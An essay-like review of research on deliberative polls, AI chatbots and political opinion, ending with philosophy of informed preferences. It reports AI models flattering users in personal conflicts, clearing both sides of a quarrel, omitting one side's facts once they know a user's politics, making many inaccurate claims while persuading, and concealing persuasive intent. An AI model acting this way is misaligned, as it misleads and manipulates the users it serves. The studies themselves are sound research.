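If the discussion did affect opinions, it could have done so through reasons or through social pressure. Goyal and colleagues also had a model rate how well speakers justified their statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. In groups that scored one point higher on justification, the link between expressed support and opinion change was stronger, at about 2.1 points instead of 1.6. Social pressure alone would not explain this, because people who only want to fit in don't need good reasons. However, the model gave high scores to statements that included examples or anecdotes, so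 a moving story about a cousin who quit work after a windfall would have counted as justification, although it is weak evidence about what $1,000 a month would do. New ideas, which the model rated separately, made no detectable difference.

People deliberate partly to hear other people's reasons, so being persuaded by another participant is not a defect in itself. It is more troubling if a person's final opinion depends on which group they joined. If the same person would have ended the weekend at 6 on the opinion scale in one group and at 7 in another, there may be no single view that they "would hold" after deliberating. Random assignment makes such differences roughly cancel out across a sample of 500, but not for one person.

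The organizers have influence too, because they choose the proposals, the briefing and the experts. In Dallas, participants moved left in four of the five areas and right on the economy. Over all 26 polarized proposals, they shifted 0.27 points to the left. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and their co-authors acknowledge that deliberation can move people either way depending on the issues selected. With more economic proposals and fewer on immigration, the same method could have produced a shift to the right.

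Bias in the briefing is harder to rule out. Experts with opposing views had checked it, yet opinion moved markedly toward sympathy for immigrants and refugees. The arguments on that side may have been better, or new to many Republicans. The briefing may also have had a slant that the experts missed. More than 90 percent of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group, but they could not easily have noticed an argument that the briefing left out. Reading the briefing without discussing it had only a weak effect, but that doesn't rule out a slant, because moderators also used the briefing to decide which arguments each group should cover. A fairer test would have two committees write separate briefings on the same proposals and randomly assign half the groups to each. If both halves ended up with similar opinions, the choice of briefing would matter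 less than critics fear.

### What deliberators wanted from chatbots

People have also deliberated on how far an assistant should adapt to its user. In October 2023, Meta, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, held a weekend forum on the principles that should guide AI chatbots. Participants talked in small groups by video, and software managed the queue of speakers. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) report the results for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, treating each country as a separate deliberation.

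One set of proposals was about whose perspectives a chatbot should draw on, and another was about whether it should use information about the user. The table uses data from Chang and colleagues to show the percentages of participants who favored them before and after deliberating.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw on international organizations, even where they conflict with local or national perspectives | 70 → 62 | 65 → 63 | 47 → 55 | 52 → 55 |
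| Draw on the user's national organizations, whatever their human rights record | 54 → 44 | 28 → 30 | 35 → 34 | 35 → 39 |
| Draw on the user's national organizations, unless their perspectives conflict with human rights or marginalize groups | 53 → 61 | 58 → 70 | 60 → 68 | 51 → 62 |
| Draw on the user's local organizations, with the same exception | 58 → 57 | 57 → 68 | 55 → 64 | 50 → 63 |
| Personalize with data such as the user's online activity | 70 → 65 | 33 → 32 | 57 → 59 | 47 → 43 |
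| Do so with the user's permission | 84 → 83 | 59 → 58 | 72 → 80 | 68 → 71 |
| Prioritize standardized responses that use no user data | 51 → 61 | 49 → 57 | 53 → 57 | 59 → 65 |
| Use past conversations even if the user is not informed | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Use past conversations if the user is informed and can see and delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |

The exception for human rights made a large difference. Before deliberating, Brazilians supported national perspectives about equally with and without it. Afterwards, 61 percent supported them with the exception and 44 percent without it. In the other three countries, support already differed between the two versions before deliberation, and the gap grew.

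Participants could approve as many proposals as they liked. After deliberating, 63 percent of German participants wanted chatbots to draw on international perspectives even where these conflict with national ones, and 70 percent wanted them to draw on national perspectives within limits. A developer would still have to decide what to do when national and international perspectives conflict on, say, the legal drinking age or the treatment of refugees.

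Participants cared a great deal about whether users know about and consent to the use of their personal data. Support for using past conversations without telling the user fell in all four countries and ended at 38 percent or lower in each. A saved note reading "Democrat, 24" that changes an assistant's answers without the user's knowledge seems to be the kind of practice they rejected. They were much more favorable when the user knows about the history and can delete it. But the proposals described using it for "the best user experience" and never mentioned an assistant that adjusts its political answers. Support for national perspectives doesn't imply support for mirroring either. A Brazilian may want a chatbot to know Brazilian law and debates without wanting it to present the majority opinion among Brazilians as the answer.

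The percentages are also imperfect evidence of change because they do not subtract the changes in the control group. Subtracting them would still leave an imperfect comparison. Researchers assigned willing respondents at random, but only 39 percent of those invited to deliberate took part, while 74 percent of the controls completed the second survey. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may differ from people who only complete another survey.

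Meta held another forum in October 2024, on AI agents, which are assistants that can carry out tasks for users. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports nearly 900 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and 1,033 controls. The participants considered how agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences". Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that the public in these countries broadly supports personalized AI within limits. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford CDDRL, the research center that houses the lab, puts more weight on the conditions. Participants liked the idea of agents but wanted control over them, and were less comfortable with agents completing tasks on their own when users could not see what was happening.

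Meta had a commercial interest in these questions because it earns most of its money from personalized advertising. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which helped run the 2023 forum, describes Meta as the forum's sponsor. Meta also chose the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, by Meta's governance director (Broxmeyer, 2024), presents the published results as something that other companies, researchers and governments can use. But a proposal that describes the use of old conversations as a way to improve the user's experience mentions a benefit and no drawback. The briefing gave arguments on both sides, which should have helped offset that framing. Opposition to the undisclosed use of past conversations also rose by 11 to 16 points in every country, so participants did not simply approve whatever would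 suit Meta. A forum with an independent sponsor could ask participants directly whether an assistant that knows a user's party should let that affect its answer to a political question.

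## What do conversations with assistants do to users' opinions?

Participants in a deliberative poll hear from a dozen strangers, some of whom disagree with them. Someone who discusses an issue with an assistant hears only from the assistant, which training may have made agreeable. Researchers test how this affects people's opinions by randomly assigning them to assistants with different instructions and comparing their opinions afterwards.

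### Agreement in private quarrels

Some of the clearest results concern personal conflicts, not politics. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either endorsed their actions or sided with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they thought they were in the right and how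 willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were in Cheng and colleagues' experiments after agreeable replies than after critical ones.

| Experiment | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with the reply credited to a person or an AI (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
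| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. About 75 percent of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received agreement. A warmer tone did not change the effect. People who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much.

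Participants rated the quality of the agreeable replies 9 to 15 percent higher, and after the live chat they were 13 percent more inclined to use the agreeable model again. A developer who trains on such ratings will tend to get a more agreeable assistant.

None of the three experiments had a neutral condition, so the table shows the difference between the effects of endorsing and critical replies. Some of that difference may come from critical replies weakening people's convictions. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. If so, a user who describes a quarrel and gets an even-handed response may take it as approval, which the designers of balanced answers may not expect.

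It is harder to measure how often assistants side with the wrong person. The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested endorsed the poster's conduct in 51 percent of cases where the forum had condemned it, but the models' moral standards might differ from those of the forum's members. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, addressed this problem by presenting both sides of each conflict. They took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had cleared, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. In one pair, the first post is from a son or daughter who refuses to help a mother who said "you know nothing", and the second is from the mother, who asks whether she was wrong to say it. GPT-4o told both of them that they were not at fault.

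On average, the models cleared both sides in 48 percent of pairs. The rate was 15 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 percent for GPT-5 and 68 percent for Llama 3 8B. The researchers ran these tests between March and September 2025, so current models may differ. GPT-4o may also have made the wrongdoers sound more reasonable than they were, in which case a model could clear both parties without flattering either. But real users also tell their own side of the story. If both people in a quarrel consult the same assistant, each may come away less willing to apologize.

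### Agreement with political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied politics directly in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, using three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. For one group, GPT-4o had instructions to affirm the participant's view of gun control, and for another, to question it. A third group discussed gun control with GPT-4o without added instructions, and a control group talked with it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and switched the topics to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

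*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic assistant made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme than in the control group and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. Agreement and challenge therefore contributed about equally to the 5-point gap in extremity between the two assistants. The same may be true of the gaps in the personal conflicts, but the two effects can't be separated there because there was no control group.

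GPT-4o without special instructions did not make users' attitudes significantly more extreme. The results for sycophantic chatbots therefore show what an assistant can do when a developer or user tells it to agree, and may overstate the effect of ordinary conversations.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested why attitudes changed. Some assistants offered facts while they agreed or disagreed, and others only validated or challenged the participant. Agreeable and disagreeable assistants differed in their effect on how extreme participants' attitudes were only when they supplied facts. Participants' enjoyment came from the validation. This suggests that a developer could keep much of what users like about an agreeable assistant, such as its warmth, while giving users facts from both sides.

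It also makes a result from Fu and colleagues more worrying. In their tests, replies left out one side's facts more often when the model had been given a description of the user's politics or an argument from the user. Leaving out facts seems to be how agreement makes attitudes more extreme, and it is hard for users to notice. Participants in Rathje and colleagues' experiments saw the sycophantic assistants as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

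### Do assistants change opinions as deliberation does?

Most users talk to an assistant that nobody has told to flatter or contradict them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) tested six such assistants on 4,088 Americans and judged their influence against deliberative polls. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that a fair discussion is a legitimate way to change minds about it. If an assistant changes opinions in the same direction as deliberation does, Hewitt and colleagues count this as provisional evidence that its influence is acceptable.

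They took 65 proposals, including the $1,000 monthly payment, on 12 topics from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Half the topics are about chatbots, because one poll was the American part of Meta's 2023 forum. Participants gave their views on the proposals in one topic before and after a conversation. Three-quarters of them discussed that topic with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. The other quarter, the control group, talked to one of the same models about travel.

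In the policy conversations, the model's only standing instruction was not to disclose its name or company. Participants could send or edit a prepared first message that asked the assistant to be a discussion partner while they explored their own views. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

About 44 percent of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a 0-to-10 scale, participants' answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on political proposals and 1.30 on chatbot proposals. These averages count movement in either direction, and some of that movement would have occurred without the conversation, since people often give different answers when asked the same question twice.

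The main test compared the average shift on each proposal with the shift in the original deliberative poll. The two shifts were positively associated for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01), where p is the probability of an association at least this strong arising by chance. The association also held within groups defined by party or initial opinion. It was not significant among people who had talked about travel (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

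That contrast supports the idea that discussing the policy mattered, but less strongly than it appears to. The control group had only a quarter of the participants, about 85 per topic compared with about 255 in the discussion group, so its averages were noisier and a real association would have been harder to detect. A significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not establish that the groups differ.

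The conversations did not bring people closer together. The table compares the changes that Hewitt and colleagues found with those in the original polls.

| Measure | Deliberative polls | Conversations with assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation), political proposals | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Spread of opinion, chatbot proposals | −0.13 | +0.10 |
| Gap between Democrats' and Republicans' averages | −0.31 | +0.03 |

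The spread of answers increased significantly from before the conversation to after it (p < 0.01), but the increase was not significantly larger than the change in the control group (p = 0.07). The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the assistants did not narrow the range of opinion, but only weak evidence that they widened it. The tiny increase in the partisan gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.71), and the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

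The six models also did not differ significantly overall in how they changed opinions, although participants liked some much more than others. They rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, such as accuracy and enjoyment, yet it changed opinions in much the same way. A developer would therefore learn little about a model's political influence from user ratings alone.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as one reason opinions did not converge, because an assistant may tell people what they want to hear more often than a fellow citizen with opposing views would. They acknowledge that they did not test this. Another possible reason is that participants in a deliberative poll share a briefing and hear the same experts, while each person in this experiment had a different conversation. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give every assistant the same briefing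 and tell half of them to press the strongest case against the user's view. If opinions converged only among users of those assistants, sycophancy would be the better explanation.

### Matching direction and matching reasons

A correlation between average shifts is weak evidence of why people changed their minds. Suppose support for the $1,000 payment falls by the same amount in a deliberative poll and after conversations with an assistant. The poll's participants might have worried about the national debt and about paying wealthy people. The assistant's users might have heard the same objections, been given a cost ten times too high, or deferred to the assistant because it sounded confident. The benchmark would not distinguish between these three cases.

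The averages can also match when different people change their views. For example, the poll might lower the average by making supporters less confident, while the conversations might lower it by making opponents more hostile. Models may also have learned the conclusions that participants reached in the earlier deliberative polls from published reports in their training data.

A general pull toward expert opinion could also produce the correlation. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports that the *Financial Times*' data editor argues AI tends to move users toward mainstream consensus and expert judgment. Deliberative polls give participants access to experts, so polls and assistants might move people's opinions in the same direction even if the assistant's users never weighed an opposing argument.

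Hewitt and colleagues accept that the mechanisms may differ. They advise against training models to reproduce the polls' results, partly because an assistant with better information might rightly lead people in the opposite direction. They recommend investigating large differences case by case, especially where the assistant's influence would benefit the company that made it. Developers can use the benchmark to find these differences, but they would need to examine a user's reasons to tell whether the user has reached a considered judgment.

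### Assistants in conversations between people

An assistant can also help people deliberate with each other, which exposes them to disagreement that a private conversation with an assistant may lack. In *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023), an assistant read people's draft messages in a political argument and suggested other ways to phrase them. People could accept a suggestion, edit it or keep their original message. The assistant improved the quality of conversations and strengthened people's commitment to democratic reciprocity, roughly a willingness to treat opponents as entitled to their views.

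In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI system as a mediator for small British groups. Each member wrote down their opinion on a question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and selected one likely to have broad support. The members criticized it, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

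The convergence there is consistent with the idea that people need to encounter each other's opinions to converge, which participants in *DeliberationBench* did not. But the system was designed to produce a statement that members would endorse, and people can endorse the same wording for different reasons or because it is vague. Christopher Summerfield, one of the researchers, later co-wrote two large studies of one-to-one conversations, one on persuasion and the other on learning.

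### When the assistant tries to persuade

In the first study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults to take a chosen position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 11.8 points further toward the chosen position than in the control group. GPT-4.5 moved them 10.5 points and Grok 3 moved them 9.1. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Training a larger model with ten times as much computing power would add only an estimated 1.6 points, less than half the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that had received different training.

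Knowing about the user made models only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and explanation of it, and trained others on data that also included age, gender, party and ideology. Personalization added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. Information persuaded people most. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Psychological techniques such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values were less persuasive than the basic instruction.

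But a checking model, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, rated only 81 percent of claims across all the conversations as accurate. When the March 2025 GPT-4o was instructed to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62 percent were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and about 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

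The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent facts, it made slightly more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. That gives developers some reason to hope they can reduce the errors without losing the useful effect of evidence.

How information persuades is less certain than the size of its effect, because users help shape these conversations. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that random assignment shows the effect of being placed in a condition, not the effect of what was said there. In its example, a 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get an uncivil chatbot and are likely to have very different conversations with it. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the instruction to use information, so the effect of that instruction is well established. But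 they did not assign the number of facts in a conversation, which might partly reflect how keen the participant was to hear them.

Whatever the mechanism, these results are a mixed sign for considered judgment. People responded to what looked like relevant evidence, as participants in a deliberative poll are supposed to. But nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes, and a user who changes their mind about the $1,000 payment may feel thoroughly informed even though ten of those claims were false.

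Later experiments measured more than opinion ratings. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), models urged people to sign real British petitions, including one backed by the Woodland Trust on protecting trees, while hiding their intention to persuade. A control group discussed neutral topics such as recycling. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is now more persuasive in writing than human experts. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning before the conversation gave people some protection. One version also disclosed the motives of the model they were about to talk to.

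Outside experiments, people seldom use assistants in order to be persuaded. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined records of real conversations and found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5 percent of users' political messages. Much of this was practical work, such as dealing with public institutions. A user who wants help with a benefit claim may never ask whether the benefit should exist. An assistant could still influence users through the facts it selects for a summary or a letter, but experiments built around a debate don't measure that.

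### What users learn

Summerfield also co-wrote *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that 13 percent of eligible British voters used an assistant for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. The paper also reports experiments with 2,858 people. According to the UK AI Security Institute's description, participants rated their belief in true and false statements about four political issues, then researched two of the issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost the same amount with either tool. The result was the same when the chatbot was instructed to be persuasive.

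Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found much the same in two American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no internet help, and about as much as people who used Google.

These results seem to conflict with the inaccuracies that Hackenburg and colleagues found, but the experiments used different models and instructions. The findings can also both be right if most of what a persuasive model tells people is true and its errors concern facts that the knowledge tests didn't cover. Even a person who learns only true things can hear just one side. For example, a user might learn that the $1,000 payment would reach people who miss out on existing benefits, but never learn what it costs. Their test score would rise without their having weighed the opposing argument.

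*Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) analyzed 397 conversations on political subjects for changes in users' knowledge and in their confidence in their understanding. Users' engagement and political efficacy (their confidence that they can understand and affect politics) mattered more than the model's explanations. The comparison was observational, so people who were already keen to learn may have engaged more. Still, the finding gives some support to an assistant that asks questions over one that delivers a polished summary.

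### How long the changes last

Most of these experiments measured opinions immediately after a conversation. A month after their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's initial effect remained. A 10-point shift would have shrunk to about 4 points, which is still large for a nine-minute conversation.

Changes in beliefs about facts may last longer than changes in opinions on policy. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had an assistant argue with each participant against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. Belief fell by about 20 percent and was still that low two months later. Someone who learns that a piece of evidence is false has a specific reason to keep the new belief, whereas an opinion on taxes depends on many considerations and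 can gradually change back as the person hears other news.

The effect of one conversation is also a poor guide to the effect of using the same assistant for years. Small effects might accumulate if the assistant agrees with a user every day, or the user might learn to discount its praise. Researchers who followed people through weeks of use found that sycophantic AI made them feel good in the moment but did not increase their intellectual humility, and that they became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. This research was about personal support, and political opinions may not respond in the same way.

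### Agreement with the user or with the user's group

In the sycophancy experiments, assistants agreed with what participants said they thought or had done. An assistant that mirrors a group instead bases its position on the user's group label, and that position may differ from the user's own. If a user shares the majority view of their party, both kinds of assistant will take the same position. But for the young Democrat who considers unconditional cash a waste, an assistant that agrees with the stated opinion will reinforce it, while one that follows the party label will argue for the payment.

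The effects on public opinion would also differ. Suppose two-thirds of Democrats rate a policy at 8 out of 10 and the rest at 2, while one-third of Republicans rate it at 8 and the rest at 2. Suppose also that each conversation moves a user one point in the direction the assistant favors. The table shows the result.

| | Democratic supporters / opponents | Republican supporters / opponents | Gap between party averages |
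|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 / 2 | 8 / 2 | 2.0 |
| Assistant agrees with each user's stated opinion | 9 / 1 | 9 / 1 | 2.7 |
| Assistant gives the majority view in each user's party | 9 / 3 | 7 / 1 | 4.0 |

In this example, agreeing with users' stated opinions drives members of the same party apart. Mirroring the party leaves the distance between them unchanged but doubles the gap between the parties, because dissenters move toward their own party's majority. Real users might resist an assistant that argues against them, in which case mirroring would widen that gap less. In *DeliberationBench*, the spread of opinions grew slightly and the partisan gap hardly moved, which looks more like the effect of agreeing with stated opinions. But the spread did not grow significantly more than in the control group, the change in the partisan gap could easily be chance, and the assistants often had no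 way of knowing a user's party.

Evidence about group mirroring comes mainly from studies of models' behavior. *AI Pandering* tests whether ChatGPT and Grok adapt political information to a user's ideology, how quickly this develops within a conversation, and whether it carries over to later conversations on unrelated topics. It also looks for the same pattern in records of real conversations. Such audits can show that users with different politics receive different information, but not how that information affects their opinions.

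The small effect of personalization in the persuasion experiments doesn't settle the matter either, because those models used personal data to argue for a position the researchers had chosen. A mirroring assistant uses the data to choose the position, so its users would hear different conclusions, not just different arguments for the same one. Researchers could measure the effect of mirroring by giving assistants each user's real party and randomly varying whether the assistants may use it. The most informative participants would be people who disagree with their party, because only they would get opposite answers from an assistant that follows their party and one that agrees with them.

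## Why might considered judgments deserve more weight than stated opinions?

An assistant can strengthen, weaken or replace a user's opinion. Whether this helps the user depends partly on whether the opinion they would reach on reflection deserves more weight than the one they hold now. Economists and philosophers worked on this question long before AI assistants existed, mostly while trying to explain what makes a person's life go well. Their work supports an argument in four steps.

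1. An adviser should serve what a person has most reason to want or believe, by that person's own lights.
2. Stated opinions often rest on errors, missing facts or pressure.
3. Views that people form under better conditions have fewer of these defects.
4. An adviser should therefore give those views more weight.

The argument applies to advisers. Someone who counts votes or speaks for a client as a delegate has to take opinions as they are. Even for advisers, the argument leaves some weight for stated opinions, since they are still evidence of what a person cares about.

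Most of the theories behind the argument concern what is good for the person who has the preference. A program costing $3 trillion a year also affects everyone else, so even a carefully considered judgment about it could be wrong about what the country should do. The argument helps an adviser decide which of a user's views to take more seriously, but it doesn't guarantee that those views are correct.

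### By whose standard?

In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), the economist John Harsanyi argued that the final test of what is good for someone is that person's own wants, a principle he called "preference autonomy". But he thought it absurd that we should have the same duty to help people satisfy unreasonable wants as reasonable ones. To keep both ideas, he distinguished people's manifest preferences, which their behavior reveals, from their true preferences. Manifest preferences include any that come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing.

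On Harsanyi's view, to say that someone wants something bad for them can only mean that this want conflicts with a deeper one. His view doesn't support an adviser who simply thinks the user should care less about waste and more about freedom, because that adviser is applying a different standard from the user's.

Harsanyi thought society should ignore sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they were among a person's true preferences. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), the political theorist Robert Goodin tried to justify as much of this filtering as he could by appealing to the person's own preferences. For example, a smoker who has tried several times to quit wants a cigarette but also wants to stop wanting cigarettes. Helping them quit puts one of their own preferences ahead of another. This justification only works if the smoker really does want to stop wanting cigarettes, and the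 easiest way to find out is to ask them.

### How stated opinions go wrong

Stated opinions can rest on poor knowledge of the facts or on influences people don't notice. Before deliberating in Dallas, the participants in America in One Room got only 46 percent of the organizers' factual questions right. Party endorsements decided how the students in Cohen's experiment viewed a welfare plan, though the students believed they were judging its details.

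It is harder to notice when people have stopped wanting something because they can't have it. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In another essay in the 1982 collection, the social theorist Jon Elster calls preferences like the fox's adaptive. If we went only by what the fox wants, we would conclude that keeping him from the grapes does him no harm, but he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't reach them. Sen and Williams give a more serious case, in which people under a severely oppressive regime don't dare to want freedom.

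Elster contrasts adaptation with learning. A farm worker who moves to the city may come to prefer it. If he has learned what city life is like, he will probably still prefer it after moving back to the farm, but if he has only got used to it, moving back will reverse his preference. Elster also tentatively suggests that a change in people's options may make them indifferent between two things but shouldn't reverse their ranking of them. He imagines a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but who, once inside, comes to prefer being a guard even to being free. Such a reversal suggests that the situation has shaped the preference without the person choosing it.

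People's opinions about the $1,000 payment could also reflect adaptation to their circumstances. A cashier who gave up on college years ago may say that extra money wouldn't change her life. If the payment would make college affordable, her lack of interest today is weak evidence of what the payment would be worth to her.

In *Preferences and Politics* (1991), Cass Sunstein argued that governments can't simply defer to existing preferences, because laws help create them. Laws affect which options people have and what they regard as already theirs, and people tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Alaska has paid its residents an unconditional yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. An Alaskan may see that money as a right, while a Texan may see a similar payment as a handout. By Elster's distinction, the Alaskan may have learned from experience that such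 payments do little harm, or may just have got used to receiving one.

An opinion with a suspicious origin can still be right. Elster points out that someone may expect a promotion out of wishful thinking and also have good evidence that it is coming. Evidence that an opinion came from party loyalty or adaptation is therefore a reason to check the opinion rather than reject it.

### What better conditions add

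In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. Nobody may use prestige, praise, rewards or punishments to influence the result. An assistant that congratulates users on their insight would break this rule, even if it also gave them every relevant fact.

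In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) turned the informed person into an adviser. His example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated, or that milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with full information, unlimited imagination and no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so these are good for Lonnie even though he would rather have milk.

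Railton asks what a person's informed self would want for their actual self, because the two may have different needs. Lonnie-Plus, the informed version of Lonnie, has no use for more information but might want Lonnie to have some. Similarly, a perfectly disciplined version of a user might prefer cash to a food voucher, but choose the voucher for the actual user, who tends to overspend.

Lonnie's case is persuasive because his mistake is purely factual. The essay *On the limits of idealized values* describes other changes that people might count as improvements, but that involve more than correcting a factual mistake. Denny knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but he is inclined to buy a grand piano instead. He would donate if he imagined those lives more vividly. Cindy wants to raise average well-being, but would switch to raising the total if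 she learned more, through philosophical argument, about what her current view implies.

Vividness can also make a judgment worse. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the philosopher Allan Gibbard described an honest official who might start taking bribes if he vividly imagined what the money could buy. In a conversation about the $1,000 payment, a story about a woman who could afford to leave a violent partner would have a different effect from one about a man who spent the money on drink. Both stories could be true, so an assistant would have to tell both, and it would still need figures on how common each case is.

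Correcting only some of a person's mistakes can move them further from the view they would hold if they made none. Suppose a user rates the payment at 5 out of 10 because two errors cancel out. They greatly underestimate its cost, which raises their rating by 2 points, and they wrongly expect it to cause mass unemployment, which lowers it by 2. If the assistant corrects only the cost, the rating falls to 3, although correcting both errors would leave it at 5. Presenting facts selectively can therefore mislead people even when every fact is true, and Fu and colleagues found that models did so more often when they knew a user's politics.

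So the third step tends to hold, and it is most reliable when the new conditions correct errors on both sides of the question.

### Is there a single informed standpoint?

Theories of this kind assume that there is some particular thing a fully informed person would want. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) recalls an objection that he, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and David Velleman had each raised in earlier articles. To compare all the lives open to them, people would need to know what each would be like from the inside, but some experiences rule out others. For example, someone who has had many kisses can no longer find out what a different first kiss would have been like. Rosati also argued that people's personalities affect what they can appreciate, so no single point of view lets someone fully appreciate every life they could lead.

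Railton had suggested a partial answer. People can often say how learning one more fact would change what someone wants, as when Lonnie learns what milk would do to him. Many small steps like this might add up to full information, provided that their order doesn't matter, a condition Railton called a big "if".

The order in which a user considers evidence about a factual question shouldn't matter under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities. Suppose a user thinks the payment is equally likely to greatly reduce employment or not, odds of 1 to 1. One study's results are three times as likely if the payment would greatly reduce employment, and a separate study's results are twice as likely if it wouldn't. The user should multiply the odds by 3 for the first study and by ½ for the second, which gives 3 to 2 whichever study they read first. People often give too much weight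 to what they hear first, but they can correct that error. No similar rule exists for deciding how much a poor family's security matters compared with a taxpayer's claim to their earnings, so reflecting on these in a different order might lead to a different answer without a mistake in either case.

An adviser, however, doesn't need to know what a user would want after living every possible life. It is enough that the user's view would improve if they learned what the payment costs and heard the best case on each side. Sobel, who helped develop the objection, still considers informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being. The objection is stronger against anyone who claims to know exactly where a user's reflection would end.

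### Why improve on what people already want?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what justifies idealization, or replacing people's actual preferences with those they would have under better conditions. He compared it to keeping a watch's battery charged. We do this because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch determined the time, it could never be wrong, and we would have no such reason to keep it charged. But many informed-preference theorists are subjectivists, who believe that things are good for people because people want them. As Sobel explains, Enoch thinks they face a dilemma. If they stick to actual desires, they have to say that milk is good for Lonnie because he wants it. If they improve the desires to get the right answers, they assume that there are right answers independent of desire,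 which subjectivists deny.

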